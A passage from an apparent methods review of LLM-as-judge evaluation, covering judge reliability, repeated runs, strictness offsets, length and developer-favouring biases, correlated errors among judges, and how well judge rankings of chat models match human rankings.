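All these figures describe how well a panel of LLM judges would reproduce its own scores, not whether people would give the same scores. If every judge overrates the same model, the formula counts that shared error as a real difference between models, which raises the reliability.

Anand tested this on SummEval, the collection of news summaries from 16 systems, by increasing the design from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and 50 articles. Reliability rose from .711 to .959, but Kendall's *τ* between the judges' ranking and that of three human experts rose only from .596 to .710, with no improvement over the last four increases in size. In every design, the judges' top three systems included, on average, fewer than one of the experts' top three.

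In the same data, the variance from interactions between system and rater, relative to the real differences between systems, was .07 to .13 for LLM judges, .34 for experts and .67 for crowd workers. This gives a single LLM judge a ceiling of about .88 to .93, compared with .75 for one expert and .60 for one crowd worker. A developer who wants stable scores would therefore choose the LLM judge, but the higher ceiling doesn't make its scores match the experts' opinion if it consistently disagrees with them.

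A reliability study without human ratings can therefore show that a judge panel is too small, but not that a large enough panel's scores are correct.

### Running the same judge again

Averaging repeated runs of a judge reduces its random error, but how much this helps depends on whether the user needs a verdict on one response or a score for a model.

Running the judge several times can help a good deal when judging single responses. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models by having each compare the same pairs of responses to 29 questions 50 times. On average, one run matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs in 86.6% of cases. A majority vote of three runs matched it in about 90% of cases, and a vote of 11 runs in 95%. About half the questions were much harder and needed 15 runs to reach 90%.

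The two judges also scored each response from 1 to 10, again 50 times. The ICC for a single run was .575 for GPT-4o mini and .774 for GPT-4.1 mini. Averaging five runs would raise these to .87 and .94, by the Spearman–Brown formula. Yagubyan chose pairs of good responses that were close in quality, and the narrow range of scores probably made both ICCs lower than they would be for more varied responses.

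Repeating a judge's ratings brings the result closer to that judge's long-run verdict, which may differ from another judge's. In Yagubyan's study, even with 50 runs each, the two judges preferred the same response on only 22 of the 29 questions. Yagubyan did not collect human ratings, so we don't know which judge was closer to people on the other seven.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, did compare repeated runs with human labels. Three open-weight models each judged three times whether summaries were factually consistent with their source articles. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent summaries:

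| Judge | Agreement between its own runs (Krippendorff's alpha) | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of the majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | .33 | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | .63 | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 3 | .79 | 79.4% | 80.6% |

Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy by only one to three percentage points. Using a better judge made a much larger difference. A single run of Qwen 3 was 18 points more accurate than the majority of three runs of Llama 3.1. Turning off the randomness in text generation makes a judge give the same answer each time, but accuracy was slightly lower than for an average single run.

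Repeating a judge's runs helps even less for model averages, because averaging over prompts already removes most of the random error. With one judge and 30 MT-Bench prompts, Anand's variance components imply that unlimited repeats would raise the reliability from .46 to .48, while adding one run from a second judge would raise it to .59. In his calculations, running each judge once was best at every budget.

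A pilot study still needs some repeats to measure this error, and the judge has to produce a new answer each time. When Anand first ran his judges three times, 99.8% of the repeated requests returned a stored copy of the earlier answer. He caught this by checking the response identifiers, and would otherwise have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

### The score itself and the ranking

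The judge's strictness does matter to users who need the score itself, such as a safety team measuring what share of a model's responses is unsafe.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared sources of error for this kind of score. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, three judges rated 141 responses from four models. Messing varied the wording of the judges' instructions and repeated each rating. These sources contributed most to the variance of the average safety score:

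| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judge's reaction to particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judge's reaction to particular wordings of the instructions | 12.4% |

The general effect of the wording and the random error between runs each contributed less than 0.5%. The choice of judge ranks first partly because Messing counts differences in strictness between judges as error, as an ICC for absolute agreement does, while Anand's formula leaves them out.

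Messing then projected that three judges with three wordings each would cut the standard error of the safety score by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge with one wording. Increasing the design to five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Using fewer responses and more judges at the original cost would cut it by 9%, so most of the gain comes from paying for more ratings.

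The ranking of the sources of variance changes with the task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no judge, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so adding questions helped most. Messing therefore recommends running a small pilot study with the actual judges and prompts before deciding what to add.

Ignoring differences between judges also makes confidence intervals misleading. Messing used 4,676 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The target was the average score over three judges and five wordings. With 100 pairs, the usual 95% interval from one judge and one wording covered the target about as often as it should. With 2,000 pairs, it did so only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed the interval but left it centred on one judge's score instead of the target.

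Averaging over judges and wordings also brought the results closer to people's votes. Where both people and the judges chose a winner, agreement rose from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges scored each response separately, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared two responses directly. The comparison changes judges and wordings together, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the extra judges.

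Messing's analysis does not include the model-by-judge interaction, so it can show how precisely a panel measures the overall safety rate, but not whether a different judge would rank the four models differently.

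## Errors that averaging leaves in place

Rating more prompts reduces the random error in a judge's scores, but not errors that push in the same direction every time. These systematic errors come in three main kinds:

- **An offset** is a constant difference in strictness, such as a judge that scores every response half a point higher than people do.
- **A feature bias** depends on some property of the response, such as its length.
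- **A model bias** affects one model's responses whatever they contain, for example because the judge favours models from its own developer.

### What each error does to a ranking

Suppose that people and three LLM judges have rated four models for guardedness, on enough responses that random error is negligible. The first judge has a constant offset of 0.5 points from the human ratings. The second adds 0.4 points for every 100 words a response runs above 250 and subtracts 0.4 for every 100 words below. The third rates model B 1 point higher than people do and otherwise agrees with them.

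| Model | Average length | People | Judge with offset | Judge with length bias | Judge with model bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 words | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| B | 400 words | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| C | 100 words | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| D | 300 words | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Pearson's *r* with people | | | 1 | .71 | .63 |

The offset doesn't change the ranking or the correlation, so it matters only when someone uses the scores themselves, as in the earlier example of a review threshold. The length bias makes B look more guarded than C, because B writes four times as much. The model bias moves B from third place to first.

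Averaging removes part of a length bias. Within one model, the judge scores long answers too high and short ones too low, and these errors cancel. The effect of the model's average length remains. If all four models averaged 250 words, the length bias would disappear from their averages but would still distort the scores of single responses.

The errors also differ in how easy they are to correct. A small sample of human ratings is enough to estimate an offset. A larger sample, with responses of varied lengths, can reveal a length bias, and the correction also works for models that no person has rated. But if a judge overrates model B in particular, people have to rate model B to find that out.

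### Strictness in essay scoring

Essay marking provides some of the best measurements of offsets. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports a preregistered audit in which 12 LLM judges each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays three times. The essays were for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and were scored from 0 to 1,000. The judges' averages ranged from 30 points above the human scores (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below them (Claude Sonnet 4.6).

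The correlations with human scores did not reflect this 219-point spread, as they all fell between .47 and .56. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of .53, but Sonnet's scores were 149 points lower on average.

The human scores came from online practice platforms that don't identify the markers, so we can't be sure how strict each judge is by the exam's real standard, but the spread between judges doesn't depend on that standard. In a second collection, of English essays, two trained raters scored each essay. The raters' averages differed by 1% of the scale or less, while the LLM judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it.

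Scoring an essay repeatedly made a judge's score more stable but no more accurate. Correcting the judge with a few human-scored essays worked better. The typical error on the Portuguese essays was 191 points without correction. It fell to 167 when Sunkavalli used ten human-scored essays to estimate and correct each judge's offset, and to 160 with 100 essays. Most of the error remained because the judges also disagreed with people about which essays were better.

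With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays even though people had passed them. Correcting its offset reduced this to 10%, but the judge then passed another 16% that people had failed.

The offset was not always constant either. On the Portuguese essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this is a statistical artefact, because the essays people scored lowest include some they marked too low by chance, and any second rater would tend to score those higher. For the English essays, Sunkavalli avoided this problem by grouping essays by one rater's scores and comparing the judges with the other rater. The pattern held in two of the four essay sets, was absent in one and reversed in one. Subtracting the same number from every judge's score may therefore be too simple a correction.

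Changing the version of a judge also changed its strictness. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points, and moving from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. The other three version changes shifted scores by 19 to 71 points, and all five shifts were larger than chance would explain. A developer who upgrades the judge between two evaluations could mistake such a shift for a change in the model under test. The developer can check for this by having both versions score the same responses. In the audit, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest took about 100.

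### Halo

Sunkavalli also tested for halo, in which a rater's overall impression of an essay affects the scores for all its traits. Halo acts like a feature bias, with the overall impression as the feature. In behavioural ratings, a rater who dislikes a response might score it as both unresponsive and guarded. The audit measured halo as the correlation between trait scores that remains after allowing for the essay's general quality.

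The preregistered comparison suggested that LLM judges have more halo than trained people, with an average of .26 against .15. But the judges had rated Portuguese essays and the people English ones. When both rated the same traits on the same English essays, the result reversed:

| Essay set | Median LLM judge | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

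Sunkavalli added this check after seeing the first result and treats the question as unresolved. Asking for each trait in a separate request reduced the median halo of six cheaper judges from .31 to .16.

### Verbosity scores and word count

The 25-model study may show a feature bias. Across models, the judges' verbosity scores correlated at .87 with average word count, while human raters' scores correlated at .44. Contreras concludes that LLM judges weigh length too heavily, a bias earlier researchers had also reported.

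The two correlations overstate the difference. People's verbosity averages are so noisy that even a perfect measure would correlate with them at only about .56. Dividing .44 by .56 gives a corrected correlation of .79, not far below .87. The raters were also partly supposed to notice length, since a response that gives more information than the user asked for will usually be longer.

Disclaimers give better evidence of a real difference between people and judges. People's verbosity scores correlated at .41 with the number of disclaimers in a model's responses, and the judges' at .48. People's scores tracked disclaimers almost as closely as word count, while the judges' scores tracked word count much more closely than disclaimers. Noise in the human ratings can't explain this, because it lowers both human correlations by the same factor. People may object more to a particular kind of padding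 than to length itself. This is only a hint, because with 25 models the 95% interval for the correlation between people's scores and disclaimers runs from .01 to .63.

Other studies have tested whether length makes an answer look better, rather than more verbose. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the direction of the bias depends on the judge. When one of two responses contained added filler, three judges tended to prefer the longer response, Claude slightly preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges, though it used only one set of instructions for comparing pairs. Because not every LLM judge rewards length, a developer needs to test the particular judge and instructions.

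### When judges agree with models' self-descriptions

Contreras also found evidence of a shared bias by comparing ratings of the models with the models' answers about themselves. On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at .53 with the LLM judges' scores but only .18 with human ratings, even though the judges' scores and human ratings correlated at .59. Perhaps language models learn in training what a helpful assistant should sound like, and this affects both how they describe themselves and how they judge other models.

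Contreras compared the correlations of .53 and .18 using Steiger's test, which is for two correlations that share a variable, here the self-descriptions. The test also accounts for the correlation between people's and judges' scores. The difference had a *p*-value of .042. This is weak evidence, because there were five traits to test and the difference would not be significant after correcting for that.

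Steiger's test also doesn't allow for the noise in the human averages, whose reliability for responsiveness is .47. If the self-descriptions really matched people's and judges' views equally well, we would still expect a correlation of only about $.53\times\sqrt{.47}=.36$ with the human averages. Noise could therefore account for about half of the gap between .53 and .18.

A further check avoids this problem. Suppose that a single common factor, such as how responsive the models really are, is the only thing that connects the three sets of scores. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be its correlations with the self-descriptions, the judges' scores and people's scores, none of them negative. Each observed correlation is then a product of two of these, and

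$$r_{\text{self, people}} = ac \;\ge\; ab \times bc = r_{\text{self, judges}} \times r_{\text{judges, people}}$$

because $b^2$ can't exceed 1. Noise in the human ratings lowers $c$, which appears on both sides, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The right-hand side is .32 before rounding of the correlations, and the observed .18 is lower. This suggests that the judges and the self-descriptions share something that people's ratings lack. But the difference of −.14 has a 95% interval from −.36 to .07, so a single common factor remains possible. An earlier version of the paper had ruled it out, before Contreras corrected the scoring of the questionnaire.

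Length and formatting don't seem to explain the pattern. When Contreras controlled for average length, the amount of formatting and the number of exclamation marks, the correlation between self-descriptions and judges rose from .53 to .67, and the correlation between self-descriptions and people rose from .18 to .30. Any common element must be harder to count than these features.

The other traits don't suggest that self-descriptions generally agree better with LLM judges than with people. On verbosity, the self-descriptions correlated better with people (.40) than with judges (.20), and on guardedness they correlated slightly negatively with both. But a developer who checked the questionnaire only against LLM judges would have wrongly concluded that it measures responsiveness fairly well.

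### Why agreement among judges cannot reveal a shared bias

A bias that all the judges share counts as reliability. Suppose each judge's model averages have three parts: differences that people also see (variance .10), a bias that all the judges share (.05), and a bias peculiar to that judge (.05). Any two of these judges would correlate at $(.10+.05)/.20=.75$.

A second group of judges has no shared bias. The differences that people also see have a variance of .15, and each judge's own bias again has a variance of .05. Two judges from this group also correlate at .75. Nothing in the judges' scores distinguishes the groups, but they agree with people to very different degrees:

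| Judges in the ensemble | Reliability of the ensemble | *r* with people, shared bias | *r* with people, no shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .75 | .71 | .87 |
| 3 | .90 | .77 | .95 |
| Unlimited | 1 | .82 | 1 |

An ensemble helps in both groups because it averages out errors specific to each judge, such as random error, one judge's bias toward a particular model, and opposing length biases. Averaging does not reduce the bias that the judges share, so in the first group even a perfectly reliable ensemble reaches only .82.

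In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (September 2026), nine people scored 300 responses, and two small LLM judges scored each response three times. The judges' correlations with people were only .275 and .340. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen did so for 92.3%, so averaging each judge's repeated scores would leave most of them unchanged.

The two judges correlated at .531 with each other, more than either did with people. They still correlate at about .48 if we hold the human score constant, so they departed from the human scores in similar ways. Averaging their standardised scores would therefore raise the correlation with people only slightly, from .34 for Qwen alone to about .35.

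These results may not carry over to stronger judges or better responses. All 300 responses came from one very small model, a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The human scores also agreed unusually closely for separate ratings on a 100-point scale, with an average correlation of .967 between pairs of the nine raters.

Larger panels also share errors. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth about

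$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of .39 between the errors of nine judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. With the same correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in total. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5. A unanimous verdict from such a panel is much weaker evidence than ten separate opinions.

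Choosing judges from different companies may reduce the overlap in their errors but doesn't guarantee independence. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that models learn from overlapping texts and go through similar training, so they can agree strongly while all missing something that matters to people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier research that found highly correlated errors among larger, more accurate models, even from different providers.

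Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, tested whether consensus among language models makes their ratings match a measured outcome better. Sixteen models rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, and agreed more with one another than with expert observers. Hardy and Kim then compared the ratings with how much each teacher's pupils had learned over the year. Keeping only the lessons on which three models agreed did not bring the ratings closer to the learning gains, and often made the match worse. Giving more weight to models that did well on tests of teaching knowledge didn't help either.

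The models may agree with each other partly because they read only transcripts of the lessons, while the experts watched videos. That would be a simpler explanation than shared bias. Learning gains are also a noisy measure that depends on much more than one lesson. But neither point is a reason to trust the models' consensus, and adding more models can't remove the error caused by the missing video.

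### Biases in the human ratings

When people and LLM judges disagree, the gap does not show which of them is wrong. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human ratings are an unreliable gold standard, partly because people can overlook false information and be swayed by signs of authority. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) cites evidence that people and language models have significant but different biases. Some of the items that all nine judges in the panel study got wrong may have had the wrong reference label.

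The word-count result could also come from errors by the human raters. A rater paid a fixed sum to read six responses may skim the long ones and miss how much they include that the user never asked for. An LLM judge reads every response in full, so its higher verbosity scores for long answers might be correct.

Researchers could separate these explanations by rewriting a set of responses to be longer without adding information, then having people and judges rate both versions. A rater who scores the longer version higher on giving unrequested information is reacting to length. If the judges did this and people did not, the word-count result would reflect a bias in the judges.

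A developer who wants to know how guarded a model seems to its users needs to predict people's impressions, including mistaken ones. When agreement with people is the goal, *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) recommends correcting LLM judges relative to human preferences. If the developer instead wants to know whether the model leaves out safety information that users need, human raters who overlook the omission are a poor standard.

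LLM judges can also make the same errors as human raters. *AltRA-Test* (2026) notes that no test that uses human ratings as its reference can detect these errors, because the judge and the raters agree.

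## Evidence from rankings of AI systems

In the 25-model study, people and LLM judges agreed more closely on model averages than on single responses. This also happens when they rate the quality of search results or chat answers instead of traits such as guardedness, but not with every judge or every set of systems. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five LLMs judge the same nine chat models, and the judges' rank correlations with people ranged from .17 to .89.

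### Precedents in translation and search

Machine-translation researchers have compared automatic quality scores with human ones since before LLM judges existed, both for single sentences and for whole translation systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) describes results from the Conference on Machine Translation's annual competition. The leading automatic scores correlated with human scores at up to .9 across all the competing systems. The correlation was much lower across only the best few systems, and sometimes negative across the best four.

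Search systems are evaluated in a similar way. An assessor reads a query and a passage and labels how relevant the passage is. A formula then combines the labels for all the passages a system returned into a score for that system. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes a 1998 paper by Ellen Voorhees, which showed that people disagree about relevance but that their disagreements don't change the order of the systems. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) gives reference values from earlier comparisons of two kinds of human labels. Cohen's kappa was .52 between the labels, and Kendall's *τ* was .90 between the resulting system rankings.

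*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an LLM could supply the relevance labels. Nineteen teams had submitted 77 runs to the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference, each run being one system's results for a set of queries. Professional assessors and GPT-4o labelled passages for the same 27 queries. On a measure based on each system's first 20 results, the rankings of the runs from the human and GPT-4o labels had a *τ* of .89.

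*τ* averaged only .55 when calculated for one query at a time. It rose to .77 when each run's score was averaged over nine randomly chosen queries and to .81 with 18, consistent with the statistical model of averaging. GPT-4o was also more lenient than the assessors. They agreed on the top grade for 263 passages, but GPT-4o also gave it to 384 passages that the assessors graded one level lower. This leniency did little harm to the ranking.

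Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that LLM labels can replace human labels for ranking runs. They had no second set of human assessors, so their data don't show whether other people would have agreed with the first set more closely than GPT-4o did.

### JuStRank

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, had 48 judge configurations score the responses of 63 chat models to 500 prompts, about 1.5 million scores in total. They then compared each judge's ranking of the models with the ranking from people's votes on Chatbot Arena.

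Forty of the configurations combine ten LLMs with four ways of asking for a judgment. The judge gave a score from 0 to 100, chose a label from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", answered yes or no to whether the response was good (with the probability of "yes" as the score), or compared the response with one from GPT-4. The other eight are reward models, which developers build to score responses while training other models.

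The best configuration, Qwen2.5-72B with verbal labels, reached a *τ* of .83, and the tenth-best judge model reached .78. At .83, the judge and the voters disagree on the order of about one pair of systems in twelve. These values slightly overstate the agreement, because Gera and colleagues list each model with the method of asking for judgments and combining scores that came closest to the Arena ranking.

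How an LLM was asked to judge responses mattered almost as much as which LLM was used. Direct scores and labels worked better than comparisons with GPT-4's response for every LLM except GPT-4o. Anand found pairwise comparison the most reliable method, but he measured how well judges agreed with each other rather than with people.

Many judges exaggerated the differences between systems. Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer the stronger system more than 90% of the time where voters preferred it about 80% of the time. One likely reason is that Arena's voters have different tastes, which pulls the systems' win rates towards 50%, while a single judge applies the same preferences every time. Exaggeration doesn't change the order of the systems, and the judges that exaggerated more tended to rank the systems better (*r* = .55).

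Biases for or against particular systems distorted the rankings more. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, often putting it first. Voters ranked GPT-4-0613 27th, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. An ensemble of these judges would keep both errors. Judges whose bias varied more from system to system also tended to rank the systems less accurately (*r* = −.56).

JuStRank has no item-level correlation because the Arena votes cover different prompts and responses from those the judges scored. Gera and colleagues instead looked at the judges' accuracy on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, and found that more accurate judges did not always rank systems better.

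In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same responses to compare 12 LLM judges at both levels. They ordered the judges by accuracy on single comparisons, then by how well each one ranked the systems, and the two orders differed substantially. Errors distort a ranking when they fall mainly on one system, and a judge's overall error rate is a poor guide to whether they do.

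Their results also show how much JuStRank's high correlations depend on good judges. Across 18 systems answering the Arena-Hard prompts, GPT-4o's ranking had a Spearman correlation of .94 with Chatbot Arena's, while Llama 2 7B's had a correlation of .28. The prompts also mattered, as Qwen2.5-72B's correlation was .84 on the Arena-Hard prompts but .49 on the AlpacaEval prompts, which are easier to collect.

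### Single votes and rankings from the same battles

Han and Kim measured both levels of agreement on the same data. They took 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, each with a user's request, responses from two of nine systems, and the user's vote for one of them. The battles cover 33 of the 36 possible pairs of systems. Five LLMs judged every battle twice, once with the responses in each order. If a judge chose different systems in the two orders, Han and Kim counted its verdict as a tie.

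Before collecting these verdicts, Han and Kim registered a prediction that the median kappa with the votes would be below .60 and the median *τ* with the human ranking above .80. The second half failed. The median kappa was .22 and the median *τ* was .67:

| Judge | Kappa with single votes | *τ* with human ranking | Pairs of systems in the opposite order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | .30 | .89 | 2 |
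| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .27 | .89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | .22 | .67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | .20 | .67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | .05 | .17 | 15 |

Agreement on single battles looks worse than it is because Han and Kim left out battles that users had called a tie, so every tie from a judge counted as a mismatch. Ties made up between 12% and 22% of each judge's verdicts. If the votes split evenly between the two positions, the kappas imply that, in battles where the judge picked a winner, Flash-Lite agreed with the voter about 70% of the time and Luna about 54%, just above the 50% expected by chance.

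The judges that agreed better with single votes also ranked the systems better, unlike those in the two earlier studies. With five judges this could be chance, but it makes sense for a judge like Luna, because averaging can't recover a ranking from verdicts that contain almost no information about people's preferences.

The failed prediction is weaker evidence against LLM judges in general. Two of the five judges scored well above .80, and the median depends on which judges the study included. Han and Kim had registered a sixth judge but dropped it, for logistical reasons, after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result, but even without Luna the median was .78. The human ranking is also uncertain, since the votes showed no statistically significant preference for ten of the 33 pairs.

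The two larger Anthropic models agreed less with voters than the cheaper Haiku did. The larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than a casual user would, but the study didn't test this.

### Checking one judge with another

A developer without human ratings might check a conclusion such as "model A beats model B" by asking a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this with the three cheaper judges on the 23 pairs of models for which human raters had a significant preference. On average, a single judge's significant conclusions matched the human one 80% of the time. When two judges reached the same conclusion, it matched the human one 90% of the time.

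All of this gain came from Luna:

| Judge or pair of judges | Pairs with a conclusion (of 23) | Conclusions that matched people |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite each made one mistake, the same one, so checking one against the other did not reveal it. Checking Luna against either of them removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions but left 15 of the 23 comparisons undecided. A developer can therefore use this method to detect that one of two judges is bad, but not to tell which one. A majority vote of all five judges gave a *τ* of .78, lower than that of Haiku or Flash-Lite alone.

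### Pairs that never converged

Han and Kim also asked how many verdicts a judge needs before it reliably favours the same system as the full set of human votes. They drew random samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts for each pair of systems, and counted a sample size as sufficient if at least 95% of the samples favoured that system. They report results for the 23 pairs in which users chose one system at least 60% of the time.

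Human votes met the standard on all 23 pairs. Among the LLM judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite each failed on one pair, Sonnet on six, Opus on eight and Luna on 16. On these pairs, the judge's win rate was either on the wrong side of 50% or too close to it. A sample larger than 100 might help with the close pairs, but not with those on the wrong side.

### Preferences for particular developers

With nine systems, a ranking alone can't show whether a judge's errors are random or systematic. All five values of *τ* are within the range Han and Kim would expect if each judge's disagreements with voters fell at random. They looked for systematic errors by comparing how often the judges and the voters favoured each developer's systems. The table gives the difference in percentage points, with a tie counted as half a win:

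| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

On these figures, Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favour their own companies' systems, but Haiku, an Anthropic model, underrates Anthropic's systems, and Luna, an OpenAI model, strongly favours them.

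Flash-Lite's apparent preference for Google may come from exaggerating real differences between systems rather than from favouritism. Voters ranked the four systems from Google and OpenAI above Anthropic's three. A judge that exaggerates those differences, like many in JuStRank, would overrate Google and OpenAI and underrate Anthropic, as Flash-Lite and Haiku do. Gera and colleagues corrected their bias scores for this effect, but Han and Kim's table has no such correction. Exaggeration can't explain why Opus, Sonnet and Luna favour Anthropic's systems, which voters ranked lowest.

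These preferences affect the ranking more because several systems come from the same developer. If a judge agreed with people about everything except Anthropic's systems, which it put in the top three places instead of the bottom three, it would reverse 18 of the 36 pairs. That single bias would reduce its *τ* to 0. A bias of this kind probably accounts for much of Luna's result.

### One vote per battle

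Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all picked a winner in 2,351 battles, and in 15.8% of these all three disagreed with the voter. If their disagreements were independent, this would have happened in only 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, but differences between voters could produce the same result.

Suppose that 70% of users would prefer response A, and that three judges always choose A because they predict the majority perfectly. All three would disagree with the one recorded vote whenever it came from the other 30% of users. This would happen in 30% of battles, compared with 2.7% if their errors were independent, even though the judges have no bias. Each judge would also match only 70% of the votes, about the same share as Flash-Lite did, so a low kappa with single votes doesn't show that a judge is poor.

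Collecting several votes on each battle would separate the two explanations. Most new voters would side with the judges if the judges are predicting the majority, and with the original voter if the judges share a bias. Han and Kim found that the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion over the 23 pairs of systems, where the noise in single votes averages out. This is an indirect sign of voter noise, but it doesn't rule out a shared bias that affects both systems in a pair equally, because that would average out too.

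### Correlations over a few models

A correlation over nine systems, or even 25, is imprecise however many responses go into each average. Fisher's method gives an approximate 95% interval. It converts the correlation *r* over *N* models to

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{N-3}$. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives the limits for *z*, which the reverse formula turns back into correlations. For guardedness in the 25-model study, *r* is .78, so *z* is 1.05 with a standard error of .21, and the interval for *r* runs from .56 to .90.

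The same calculation for .78 and for .38, the study's correlation for deference, shows how the number of models affects the interval:

| Number of models | Interval for *r* = .78 | Interval for *r* = .38 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −.33 to .98 | −.76 to .95 |
| 9 | .24 to .95 | −.38 to .83 |
| 25 | .56 to .90 | −.02 to .67 |
| 63 | .66 to .86 | .15 to .57 |

Twenty-five models are too few to be sure that people and judges agree about deference at all. The interval for guardedness includes .60, the correlation for single responses, so we also can't be sure from this evidence alone that averaging raised the correlation.

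*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* shows how much a small difference in scores can change a correlation based on five models. The models wrote one-sentence interpretations of what speakers meant in interviews with mathematics teachers. People ranked GPT-5.1 first and Qwen 3 second, while the judge ranked Qwen 3 first, Llama 4 second and GPT-5.1 third. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was .60. It would have been .80 if Llama 4 (4.92 out of 5) and GPT-5.1 (4.82) had swapped places in the judge's ranking.

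The study recommends LLM judges for eliminating weak models, because people and the judge ranked the same two models lowest. A judge that ordered the five models at random would also rank those two lowest one time in ten. One of the two, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often produced sentences that broke off in the middle, a problem that a developer would have had little need for a judge to spot.

The human averages also came from only 12 interpretations per model, each of a different excerpt, while the judge's averages covered all 712 excerpts. The human and judge scores differed by 0.91 points on average on the five-point scale.

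On single excerpts, the judge often favoured interpretations that stayed close to the speaker's wording over those that showed understanding. When a speaker said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the speaker was astonished. People rated this interpretation 4.89, but the judge gave it a 2 for faithfulness because the speaker hadn't said so explicitly. The judge's coherence scores didn't help identify such cases, because 59 of the 60 human-rated interpretations had the top score.

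### Related models and outliers

Fisher's method assumes that the models are independent, but models from the same developer usually aren't, because they share training data and methods. The 25 models in Contreras's study come from 17 developers. If each developer's models were identical, there would be 17 independent data points, and the interval for guardedness would widen from .56–.90 to .48–.92. The true interval is probably between the two. Researchers can recompute the correlation leaving out one developer at a time, to check that it doesn't depend on one developer's models.

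A single unusual model can have an even larger effect. Suppose that the human and judge averages of 24 models are uncorrelated, and that both place a 25th model five standard deviations below the mean of the others. Adding that model raises Pearson's *r* from 0 to .50. Spearman's *ρ* is only about .12, because ranks ignore how far the last model is behind. A scatter plot of the averages would show the outlier.

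A group of weak systems also raises rank correlations. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, reanalysed the search study and found that *τ* fell from .89 to .84 when they removed the 15 lowest-ranked of 75 systems. Pairs involving those 15 made up more than a third of all pairs, but the two *τ* values imply that they contained at most about a tenth of the disagreements, with the rest among the 60 better systems.

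### Close competitors

LLM judges agree least with human raters on models of similar quality, such as a new version and the previous one, which are the models developers most often need to compare.

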